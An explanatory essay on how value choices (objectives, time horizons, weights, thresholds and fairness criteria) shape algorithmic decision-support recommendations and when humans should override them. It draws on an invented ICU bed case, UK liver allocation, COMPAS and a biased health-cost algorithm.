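# Human judgment when an algorithm's recommendation conflicts with ethical values

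## What makes a recommendation optimal and still contested

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, a ranking or a recommended action for a case they have to decide. Its designers choose an objective, the quantity that the software maximises or minimises, such as life-years gained. A recommendation is technically optimal when it is the best option by that objective, given the system's data and constraints. A technically optimal recommendation can still face a serious ethical objection, because the objective reflects a choice about what matters, and reasonable people disagree about such choices.

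The one-bed case is a constructed example with invented figures. Two patients, A and B, need the only free bed in an intensive-care unit. B has a shorter life expectancy than A because of a lifelong disability.

| | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Gain in survival | Further years if the patient survives | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 |
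| Patient B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 8 | 4.4 |

A tool that maximises life-years recommends A, by 5.0 to 4.4, while one that maximises lives saved recommends B, by 0.55 to 0.50. Both tools use the same predictions, and neither has made an error. A leads in life-years only because B's disability takes away two years. If B had the same 10 years as A, B would gain 5.5 life-years and both tools would recommend B. A doctor who balks at recommending A because the result depends on B's disability has understood the arithmetic.

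If that doctor has the authority to depart from the recommendation and gives B the bed, the decision is an override. It may be unclear whether the override is a good decision. An ethical grey zone is a case in which informed and reasonable people disagree about which option is right, and no accepted rule settles the disagreement.

Sometimes part of the question is settled by a constraint, a moral or legal requirement that rules out an option however large its benefits. A 2022 German federal statute on triage, the rationing of treatment in a shortage, required doctors rationing intensive care during an epidemic to consider only current and short-term chances of survival, and not disability, age or frailty (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). Comparing the life-years A and B stood to gain would have been unlawful under that statute. But the statute might not have determined which patient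 got the bed, because A is more likely to survive with it, while B's chance of survival improves more by getting it. In November 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court struck the statute down because the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage. The legislature still has a duty to protect disabled people in a shortage, which the court established in 2021, but German doctors currently lack the statute that spelled out how to apply that principle.

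Algorithms also make such recommendations in many settings outside intensive care. The United States already uses a weighted score to rank candidates for donor lungs and is considering the same method for hearts, according to Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. The philosopher Ruth Chang notes in *Human in the Loop!* that judges receive estimates of the chance that a defendant on bail will commit another crime. Australia uses a tool to set how much home care an older person receives. Some child-protection agencies score reports of abuse or neglect so that staff can decide which to investigate, and some armed forces use software that proposes targets. Chang observes that the person who receives the output may treat it as decisive, ignore it, or do something in between.

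*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that in most of these institutions a few people make decisions about a great many. This makes the choice of objective more important. A doctor's private view of life-years affects the patients on one ward, while a tool's objective affects the ranking in every case it handles, including those where nobody notices that another objective would have reversed the order.

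### Prediction and evaluation

Two different things go into any recommendation: a prediction of what will happen under each option, and an evaluation of how much each outcome matters. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, set this out with the standard model of choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker picks the action x that maximises

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

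where θ is the unknown state of the world, s is a prediction, F(θ | s) gives the probabilities of the various states once the prediction is in, and u is the payoff of taking action x in state θ. A better machine improves F. It does nothing for u, and the economists reserve the word "judgment" for the work of finding out what u is. Their medical example is a scan report that puts a liver mass at 66.6 per cent likely to be benign, 33.3 per cent likely to be malignant and 0.1 per cent likely not to be there at all. A physician can accept every figure and still not know whether to order a biopsy, since that depends on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. In the one-bed case the two tools share F exactly. One has a u that counts survivors and the other a u that adds up their years.

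Software can now estimate a person's priorities from their choices, which undermines the assumption Agrawal and colleagues made in 2019 that only people could do the work of judgment. They saw no way for a machine to infer how much a person values different outcomes, except in rudimentary experiments. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 volunteers from academic communities to compare pairs of possible results for the whole American heart-transplant system. The results differed in life-years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and a few other measures. After about 40 comparisons per person, the software had a formula for each volunteer's priorities, and the formulas correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of the volunteers' answers to ten further questions each.

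A machine can now estimate what somebody values, but the volunteers did not all value the same things. On average, they gave life-years a weight of 0.37 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.17. They gave the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match an average weight of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than the average. The researchers took the mean of everybody's weights and acknowledge that this is only one of many ways to combine them. Estimating what 26 people care about is a prediction, but deciding whether to allocate the country's hearts according to their average requires another value judgment.

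In a simulation of nine months of 2019, a policy that always picked the patient with the most predicted life-years to gain achieved 10.21 life-years per donor and gave transplants to 60.8 per cent of candidates from disadvantaged communities. The policy that Zilberstein and colleagues fitted to the volunteers' average achieved 10.10 life-years and 66.2 per cent. The simulation measures this trade-off but does not show whether gaining 5.4 percentage points justifies losing about a tenth of a life-year per donor. Language models that give medical advice raise the same difficulty, but it is harder to see because nobody has written down their objective. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compared such models with people on organ allocation, notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how the models behave when they face an ethical trade-off rather than an uncertain fact.

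Better prediction could settle much of the disagreement, but not all of it. In the one-bed case, a flawless tool would predict whether the bed would make the difference between life and death for each patient. If the bed never kills anyone who would have lived without it, it would save A in 50 per cent of such cases and B in 55 per cent. If the two patients' fates are also independent, the bed would save neither of them in 22.5 per cent of cases, only A in another 22.5 per cent, and only B in 27.5 per cent. The quarrel is mostly settled in these cases, because either the bed makes no difference or exactly one person needs it to live. In the remaining 27.5 per cent, the bed would save whichever patient gets it and the other would die. Either choice then saves one life, and people who all know that A would live 10 more years and B would live 8 can still disagree about whether those two extra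 years should decide.

Official guidance disagrees on this point. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a set of recommendations for neurosurgeons, treats saving the most lives and saving the most life-years as defensible ways of "maximising benefits", and suggests using life-years to choose between patients who need the same ventilator. A would get the bed on that advice. The *Israeli Position Paper* gives priority to saving the most lives and lets a patient's level of functioning count only as evidence about short-term survival, especially if the patient is disabled. If medical considerations leave a tie, the place goes to whoever came first. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, doubts that there is an objective answer to whether scarce health care should go to those who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. B, who has one chance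 in twenty without the bed, is the worse off of the two patients.

The public is no more united. In a British survey, *Which factors should be included in triage?*, respondents chose between patients with different degrees of existing disability. In three of the four scenarios, about as many people wanted to toss a coin as wanted to treat the less disabled patient, and 11 to 19 per cent would have treated the more disabled one. In the other scenario, 74 per cent preferred to treat a patient without a disability over one with a profound learning disability. The survey can't show who is right, since a majority can be prejudiced, but it is fair evidence that people share no rule that would settle a case like A and B.

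The one-bed case may mislead about how often real objectives conflict, because its figures were chosen to produce a conflict. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) ran several rationing protocols on the records of 3,707 hospital admissions of patients who had needed a ventilator. With one bed for every two patients, a rule that put younger age groups first saved about 29 more lives and 3,400 more life-years per thousand patients than a lottery. New York State's protocol, which ignores age, saved about 13 more lives and 416 more life-years. Protocols that saved more lives also tended to save more life-years, so the trade-off between the two that many ethicists had assumed did not appear. There was a different trade-off, because protocols that saved more lives overall also produced larger gaps between racial and ethnic groups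 in the number of lives saved.

This is a useful warning against inventing dilemmas, but the simulation assumed that every patient without a bed died. Under that assumption, the conflict in the case of A and B disappears, because A leads by 0.80 to 0.60 in lives and by 8.0 to 4.8 in life-years. The study therefore could not have detected a conflict like the one in their case, which arises because one patient has a fair chance of surviving without the bed and the other has almost none.

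A hospital or court that acts on a prediction changes what happens next and how it makes decisions. For this reason, *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) treats a deployed prediction as an intervention. An evaluation of a tool has to cover these effects as well as the outcomes named in the tool's objective.

### One basic value or several

Value pluralism is one explanation for why informed people can still disagree in their evaluations once the facts are known. It holds that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one another or to a single master value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes this view from relativism. A pluralist believes that more than one thing matters fundamentally, but need not think that every value system is as good as every other.

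*Positive versus Negative Liberty*, part of an Oxford lecture by Isaiah Berlin (1958), defends pluralism by appeal to experience. Berlin saw no guarantee that all true values fit together in the end, though philosophers since Plato had supposed they must. Ordinary life seemed to him full of choices between equally ultimate ends, where pursuing one means sacrificing another. Grading them all on a single scale would make moral decision "an operation which a slide-rule could, in principle, perform". Berlin was thinking of tyrants with plans for humanity, but his point about single scales also applies to a bed-allocation tool. His *The Pursuit of the Ideal* adds that values can clash inside one person without any of them being false. A doctor may care about both life-years and equal treatment of disabled patients, and feel torn between them without being confused about either.

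W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) gave pluralism a more exact form. It lists several "prima facie" duties, each binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself, and not harming others. Producing the most good is only one of these duties. Ross's test case is a choice between keeping a promise and helping someone to whom one has promised nothing, where both acts would produce exactly the same amount of good. Most people would say without hesitation that one should keep the promise. If only the amount of good counted, there would be no reason to prefer either act.

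If the hospital's own mistake had caused B's disability years ago, Ross would say the hospital owes B something for it, and neither tool has an input for that duty. Ross offers no formula for ranking duties when they conflict. In his view, a person studies the situation as fully as possible and forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is most pressing.

To a monist, who holds that one value underlies all the others, this looks like giving up. John Stuart Mill made this objection in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843. He argued that if there were several ultimate principles, one might approve conduct that another condemned, and people would need a more general principle "as umpire between them". That principle would then be the real standard, and for Mill it was happiness. Ross's answer was that a theory that tells people to produce the most good still requires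 them to compare, say, knowledge with pleasure, and that this comparison also rests on an opinion that can't be proved. He thought that counting only pleasure hardly helps, because an action's effects are endlessly varied.

Monists have better arguments than the appeal to an umpire. They can grant that people deal with many values in daily life and hold that all of these matter because they contribute to one thing, such as well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, they can explain why no amount of one good seems to make up for the loss of another by saying that each additional unit of a good may add less value. They can also explain regret after a correct choice. In Thomas Hurka's example, the choice is between five units of pleasure for one person and ten for another, and the better option leaves the first person with nothing. Monists also claim that their theory is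 simpler and explains why the items on a pluralist's list belong there. Patricia Marino replies that a simpler explanation is no improvement if there really are several values to explain. That seems right, but it shows only that simplicity cannot settle the dispute, which remains open.

Monism gives the life-years tool less support than one might expect. Mill himself insisted that even complete knowledge of causes and effects does not help people live well if they leave their ends unexamined. On a monist view, the one-bed case has a right answer, but lives and life-years are both rough stand-ins for the value that determines it. The doctor would still need a reason to think that life-years are the better stand-in for these two patients, and the scores of 5.0 and 4.4 do not provide one.

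## How value choices enter a recommendation

The two tools in the one-bed case differ in one choice, whether to count survivors or the years they live. The designers of a system in real use make several more. They decide which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look, how much weight to give each result, how high a score must be before anyone acts on it, and whether results must be equal across groups. They express each decision as a number or a column of data, and a doctor or judge who sees only the final score can't easily tell the decisions from the predictions.

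### The outcome

Many tools predict a proxy, a quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. The best-known failure of a proxy comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019) studied commercial software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for this help.

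Spending on care depends on both how sick people are and whether they can get care, so cost is an imperfect stand-in for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

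Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software would have passed a check against its own objective, predicting cost. The researchers then trained new versions on the same records to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the software predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined health and cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84 per cent.

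Whether using cost was a mistake or a contested value choice depends on what the programme was for. If the hospitals wanted to reach the sickest patients, cost was a bad proxy, and hardly anyone who saw the figures would defend it. An insurer that wanted to save money could say that cost was close to the right target. The argument would then be about whether saving money is an acceptable reason for deciding who gets a nurse.

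### The time horizon and the British liver score

A tool that adds up years also needs a cut-off. Suppose the life-years tool in the one-bed case counted only the first five years after treatment. Both patients would live longer than that if they survived, so each survivor would count for 5 years, and B would lead by 2.75 expected years to 2.5. B leads at any cut-off below 8.8 years, the point at which A's total (0.50 × 8.8) reaches B's full 4.4. A designer who stops at five years because the data stop there has decided the case for B, perhaps without noticing.

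The United Kingdom allocates livers with a cut-off of this kind. Since March 2018, its National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults waiting for a liver from a brain-dead donor by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the predicted time a patient would live with the particular liver on offer minus the predicted time without a transplant, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the official policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme. The calculation uses 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor, including the age of each.

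Choosing to allocate livers by benefit meant choosing between values. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered two other goals: giving livers to the sickest patients first, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low, or to the patients who would live longest after a transplant, which gains the most years of life from each organ. Benefit combines the two. The Trust tells patients that the goals can't be given equal weight because "they would each pick a different person".

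In April 2025, seven patient organisations objected that the score uses only five years of follow-up after a transplant. Their joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), explains that longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, which is why the limit exists, and argues that it underestimates the benefit to younger people. (PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a chronic bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties, thirties or forties.) A 30-year-old might live for decades with a new liver, but the score counts at most five of those years.

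In figures based on patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit, those aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe by the standard measures. The model predicted nearly the same survival with a transplant for both groups, 1,599 and 1,573 days, because both were close to the ceiling of about 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. Because the ceiling leaves little difference in predicted survival after a transplant, the ranking depends mostly on who would die soonest without one, and the model predicts that older patients would. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the usual minimum for joining the list.

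Part of this complaint is correct by the scheme's own stated aims. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list, and a score that ignores everything after year five measures life-years gained poorly. But a longer horizon would also involve a value choice, because it would move livers from older patients to younger ones. Someone who thinks the next five years matter equally to everybody could defend the present cut-off on principle. The older patients' risk of dying on the list is also real, if the model has estimated it correctly. Waiting-list data can bias such estimates, since the patients who stay on the list longest are not a random sample.

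The scheme's results so far are inconclusive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 10 and 11 per cent of patients before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. For patients grouped by year since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, but those years include the pandemic. Survival one year after transplant has not changed significantly. One-year figures can't show whether younger patients have lost decades of life because of the scheme.

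The score also leaves out how patients live while they wait. One person who gave testimony to PSC Support had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Patients with conditions of this sort, which the scheme calls variant syndromes, don't get a benefit score. They wait in a separate queue ordered by waiting time, and the software randomly sends each liver that reaches the main adult list to that queue with a probability of 10 per cent. NHS Blood and Transplant set that figure to match these patients' share of new registrations. This is one defensible idea of a fair share, but it doesn't follow from the survival data.

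In May 2023, the scheme's managers also changed the formula after a committee discussion. They set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though NHS Blood and Transplant had identified it as a statistically significant factor. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still lists inpatient status among the 16 patient characteristics, but a patient could not tell from the list how much it counted.

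The scheme is now due to change. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, reports that a draft of the official review recommended a simpler score built around need, with measures of quality of life, an appeals process and a calculator for patients. The draft also recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable. In November 2025 statisticians were still working out what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month the organisation's medical director for transplantation announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation (Manas, *Medical Director Bulletin*, 2025). A score built around need would address the complaint about age differently than a longer horizon would, because it would largely give up trying to count years after the transplant.

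### The weights

Designers who care about more than one outcome have to say how much each one counts. A formula can mix lives and life-years, for instance by scoring each patient in the one-bed case as

score = survival gain × years^λ

Here "years" means the further years the patient would have after surviving, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At λ = 1 the score is the expected number of life-years gained. At λ = 0 the years drop out, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1, and every survivor counts the same. In between, additional years count for something, but twice the years is worth less than twice as much. A and B tie when

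0.50 × 10^λ = 0.55 × 8^λ

Dividing both sides by 0.50 × 8^λ gives 1.25^λ = 1.1, and taking logarithms gives λ = ln 1.1 / ln 1.25 ≈ 0.43. The tool recommends A when λ is above this value and B when λ is below it.

The recommendation flips at λ = 0.43, where saving someone with twice as many years left to live counts for about a third more. Few people have an opinion about λ, but they might have one about that difference. A doctor who thinks the additional years should count for much more than that would agree with recommending A, while a doctor who thinks they should hardly matter would disagree.

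The flip point depends on the predictions. If B's gain in survival were 0.60 instead of 0.55, the flip point would rise to 0.82, and A would get the bed only if the tool counted years almost in full. If B's gain were 0.50, the same as A's, the flip point would fall to zero, and giving years any weight would favour A. A prediction error of five percentage points, which would not be unusual in intensive care, can therefore matter as much as a large difference in values.

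The designer also chooses the form of the equation. It could instead add a fixed bonus of k life-years for every life saved, which gives A a score of 5.0 + 0.50k and B a score of 4.4 + 0.55k. The scores are equal at k = 12. A committee that argued about whether saving a life is worth a 12-year bonus might well reach a different answer from one that argued about λ, even though the two patients are the same.

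The second formula is a weighted sum, which is the usual way for software to combine several aims. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, write the general version for a public body that is choosing an algorithm 𝒜:

F(𝒜) = g(𝒜) + Σ w_m ρ_m(𝒜)

In an employment service, g might be the number of job seekers who find work. Each ρ_m is another statistic the service cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and w_m is its weight. The body picks the algorithm with the highest F. The weights depend on how important the social and ethical values are, so someone must decide that before the calculation can start.

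Value choices often enter a recommendation without anyone treating them as ethical decisions. The software that steers a self-driving car picks a path by adding up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort, slow progress and energy use. The weights distribute risk among passengers, pedestrians and others whenever the car moves. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that engineers set these weights by running test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

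One alternative is to keep the aims separate and examine how each policy affects all of them. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues (2020) did this for liver transplants in the United States in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Transplant Access*, which examined how far donated livers should travel. Wide sharing lets the sickest patients receive organs wherever they live, but longer journeys damage organs and cost money. As Wang recounts, the researchers used historical records to simulate hundreds of national policies drawn from seven distribution schemes. One scheme ranked every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance livers travelled, and how transplants were spread across patients with more and less severe disease.

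Some policies turned out worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, and a planner can discard those without making a value judgment. The remaining policies make up the Pareto frontier, where switching from one policy to another improves one measure only by worsening a different one. Bertsimas and colleagues left the choice among these to transplant policymakers. Each policy on the frontier, once in force, produces a single ranking of patients for each liver, so it has a trade-off built in. Before committing to a policy, planners can use the frontier to see how much improving one measure would worsen another, which a weighted sum alone doesn't show. They can't tell from the frontier whether the remaining choice is hard, because one policy on it can be clearly better overall than another.

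A weighted sum can also exclude a reasonable policy whatever the weights are. Take three invented policies. X causes no additional deaths but leaves a regional gap of 10 points, Y causes 6 additional deaths and leaves a gap of 6 points, and Z causes 10 additional deaths but closes the gap. None of them is better than another on both measures. Put a weight of w on each death and 1 − w on each point of the gap, with w between 0 and 1, so that the lowest total wins. Y always scores 6, X scores 10(1 − w) and Z scores 10w. Either X or Z always scores 5 or less, so no value of w selects Y. Software that uses weighted sums would therefore never recommend Y, though a committee might reasonably prefer it as the moderate option.

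### The threshold for action

A score leads to action only when somebody decides how high is high enough. The usual derivation weighs two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that a person has the condition in question, C_FP the cost of a false positive (acting when there was no need) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to act when there was). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

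(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. When staff act on cases exactly at that threshold, they will on average raise nine false alarms for each real case they catch, which is an acceptable trade-off under that weighting.

The same formula shows whether to do a biopsy, the question that Agrawal and colleagues' scan report left open. With a one-in-three chance of cancer, a biopsy is worth doing if a needless one is less than half as bad as a missed cancer. Most people would agree that a needless biopsy is less than half as bad, at least for a patient who tolerates biopsies well.

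We can also work backwards from a threshold to how bad it treats one mistake as being relative to the other. Many programs use a threshold of 0.5 by default, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad, though people rarely believe they are. The lawyer William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 0.91. A child-protection agency that investigates every report with a predicted risk above 0.05 is acting as if a missed case were 19 times as bad as a needless investigation. That may be right, but a family that has been through a needless investigation might judge the harm to be greater than the agency does.

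Budgets often determine the threshold. The health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically selected the top 3 per cent of patients, and a hospital with more nurses could have selected more. The value judgment then lies in how many places to fund. Managers who later describe the cut-off as the level at which patients need help are wrong, because their budget determined it.

The results of face recognition software can depend heavily on a setting that users may never look at. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the test produced false matches and that 40 per cent of the wrongly matched members were people of colour. The ACLU had left the confidence threshold at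 its default of 80 per cent, and Amazon replied that this was lower than it recommended for such a serious purpose.

In its reply, Amazon concedes that the right confidence threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and that photo-tagging and policing need different ones. If the confidence score were a true probability, which such scores usually aren't, raising the threshold from 80 to 95 per cent would mean treating a false match as 19 times as bad as a missed one instead of 4 times. Dobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon and the ACLU had different ideas of protection. Amazon had agreed its settings with paying customers, while the ACLU was concerned with members of the public, who had not agreed to any settings.

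### Fairness requirements

Designers can also require a tool to treat groups equally, but then they have to choose what should be equal. This choice became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Judges could overrule it, and studies of similar tools show that they often do. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

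Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for everyone. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. A judge could therefore draw nearly the same conclusion from such a score whatever the defendant's race. Both ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were correct.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the two findings go together. For any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged,

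FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people not later rearrested whom the tool flagged. The base rate (p) is the share of the whole group who are rearrested. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of rearrested people whom the tool failed to flag. The identity follows from these definitions, so improving the software cannot change it. If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same PPV and FNR for both, their false-positive rates must differ.

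A tool could have a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with a base rate of 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested, and flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| Not rearrested, but flagged | 150 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

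An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both. To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 7.5 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.7, the tool would have to miss 82.5 per cent of the people in that group who are rearrested. In Broward County, the base rates were about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Putting those base rates and ProPublica's other reported rates into the identity gives false-positive rates of 44 and 23 per cent, almost exactly what ProPublica found.

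Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities instead of flags. No scoring method can meet three requirements at once unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 60 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.6 are rearrested. The second is that people who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who are rearrested also have the same average score in both groups.

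The core of the proof is short. Call the average score of people who are not rearrested x and the average score of those who are y. Calibration forces a group's overall average score to equal its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] · (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool predicts every outcome with certainty and is always right. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three requirements only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect, and neither is true in the courts.

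The theorem does not determine which requirement to give up. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward County data to estimate how one choice would affect violent crime. Detaining everyone above a single risk threshold prevents more violent crime than any other rule that jails the same number of people. Equalising the false-positive rates requires a different threshold for each race, which they estimated would raise violent crime by 7 per cent. Some defendants would also be detained while others with the same estimated risk were released.

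Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In his thought experiment, each person carries a coin labeled with its bias, and the task is to predict who will flip heads. The best possible predictor uses the labeled bias, and nobody could complain of unfair treatment. But if people with different coins are in different rooms, the predictor's error rates can differ between rooms. The example rules out all the usual statistical criteria as requirements of fairness except calibration.

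Hedden's argument seems sound for coins, whose labels are correct and whose results anyone can see. It applies less well to defendants, because COMPAS's critics and makers both used rearrest as the outcome, and rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. A tool calibrated to a distorted outcome reproduces the distortion. The health software that disadvantaged Black patients was also calibrated, but to cost. So a tool can satisfy calibration, the one criterion Hedden does not reject, and still be unfair because of the outcome its designers chose. ProPublica's comparison is best read as a reason to look for such a fault, since it does not prove one by itself.

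### Letting patients set the values

If so many of the numbers express values, the patient might reasonably ask to set them. Rosalind McDougall argues for this in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how well they promoted survival. A patient might care more about avoiding suffering than about living as long as possible. Medicine has spent decades moving away from the idea that the doctor knows best, and McDougall fears that a ranking with fixed values would bring the idea back with the computer in the doctor's place. She wants designers to make such systems "value-flexible", so that they rank the options by the patient's own priorities. This would also remind doctors and patients that the decision involves values.

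In *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replies that McDougall conflates advice with decision-making. He argues that Watson offered evidence about treatments, and the doctor and patient could still choose the third treatment on the list. He adds that machine learning could make medicine more personal because it can use far more detail about each patient than older guidelines do. His first point is right about who has the final say but less convincing about the list, because a patient who doesn't know that the order reflects survival has no reason to look at the third treatment. His second point is about tailoring predictions to the patient, but McDougall was asking about values.

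In *Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) extend her argument to diagnosis. A system that reports "positive" or "negative" applies a threshold to the predicted risk, but patients differ in how bad they consider a miss compared with a false alarm. At a predicted risk of 0.30, a patient who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should have the follow-up test, because their threshold is 0.10, while a patient who thinks the two are equally bad should not, because theirs is 0.50. If the system reports only "negative", the first patient does not learn that there was a decision to make about the test.

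Finding out what patients value is harder than the proposal implies. Zilberstein and colleagues' formulas mispredicted about a quarter of their volunteers' later answers, and frightened hospital patients would probably be less consistent than academic volunteers. For many decisions, it may be enough to show patients how the ranking changes under two or three plausible priorities and let them react.

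Flexible values also stop helping when one patient's choice takes something from another. In the one-bed case, A could set λ at 1 and B could set it at 0, and each would have a tool that recommended them for the bed. The hospital needs one λ for both patients and must be able to defend it to whichever patient doesn't get the bed. It can at least report the flip point next to the recommendation. The tool recommends A for any λ above 0.43 and B for any λ below it. A doctor who disagrees with the tool can then check whether the disagreement is about λ or about the patients' chances.

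## Finding out what the disagreement is about

A doctor who objects to giving A the bed may have spotted a mistake in A's record, or may believe that hospitals should not count years at all. Someone can correct the mistake before the decision, but an objection to counting years applies to every patient the tool ranks, so the people who chose the tool's objective need to hear it. A doctor who confuses the two may reject a sound policy because of a typing error, or order more tests when no result would change anyone's mind.

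There are five sources of conflict to check for, and a single case can involve several of them.

| Source of the conflict | Test question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or outdated input | Is everything the system has on record about this person true today? | Correct the record and run the system again |
| A relevant fact the system cannot see | Can the objector name the fact, and would it change the prediction for anyone it was true of? | Adjust the prediction and write down why |
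| An objective the person rejects | Would the objection survive if every prediction were certain? | Challenge the objective with whoever sets it |
| A constraint the objective ignores | Would the objection survive however large the benefit? | Rule the option out |
| A general rule that misfires in an unusual case | Would the rule's authors have made an exception if they had foreseen this case? | Ask for an exception |

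It makes sense to check the facts first, because they are usually the easiest to check and correcting them may end the conflict. A disagreement is a good time to do this. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) describes research in which people gave less weight to an algorithm's advice when it contradicted their own opinion. The researchers concluded that people could improve their accuracy most in these cases.

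### Wrong inputs and missing facts

Suppose A has improved since the morning's tests and now has a 0.40 chance of surviving without the bed, instead of 0.30. If A's chance with the bed is still 0.80, A's expected gain falls from 5.0 life-years to 4.0, which is less than B's 4.4. Once a nurse enters the new figure, the tool recommends B. The estimate that B would live 8 more years could also be out of date if it comes from the records of people who grew up with worse care. With A's original figures, B overtakes A if that estimate rises to just over 9 years. In either case the doctor and the tool end up agreeing without anyone having to settle an ethical question. But the doctor has to check both patients' figures with equal care, because looking only for mistakes that hurt B would miss those that help B.

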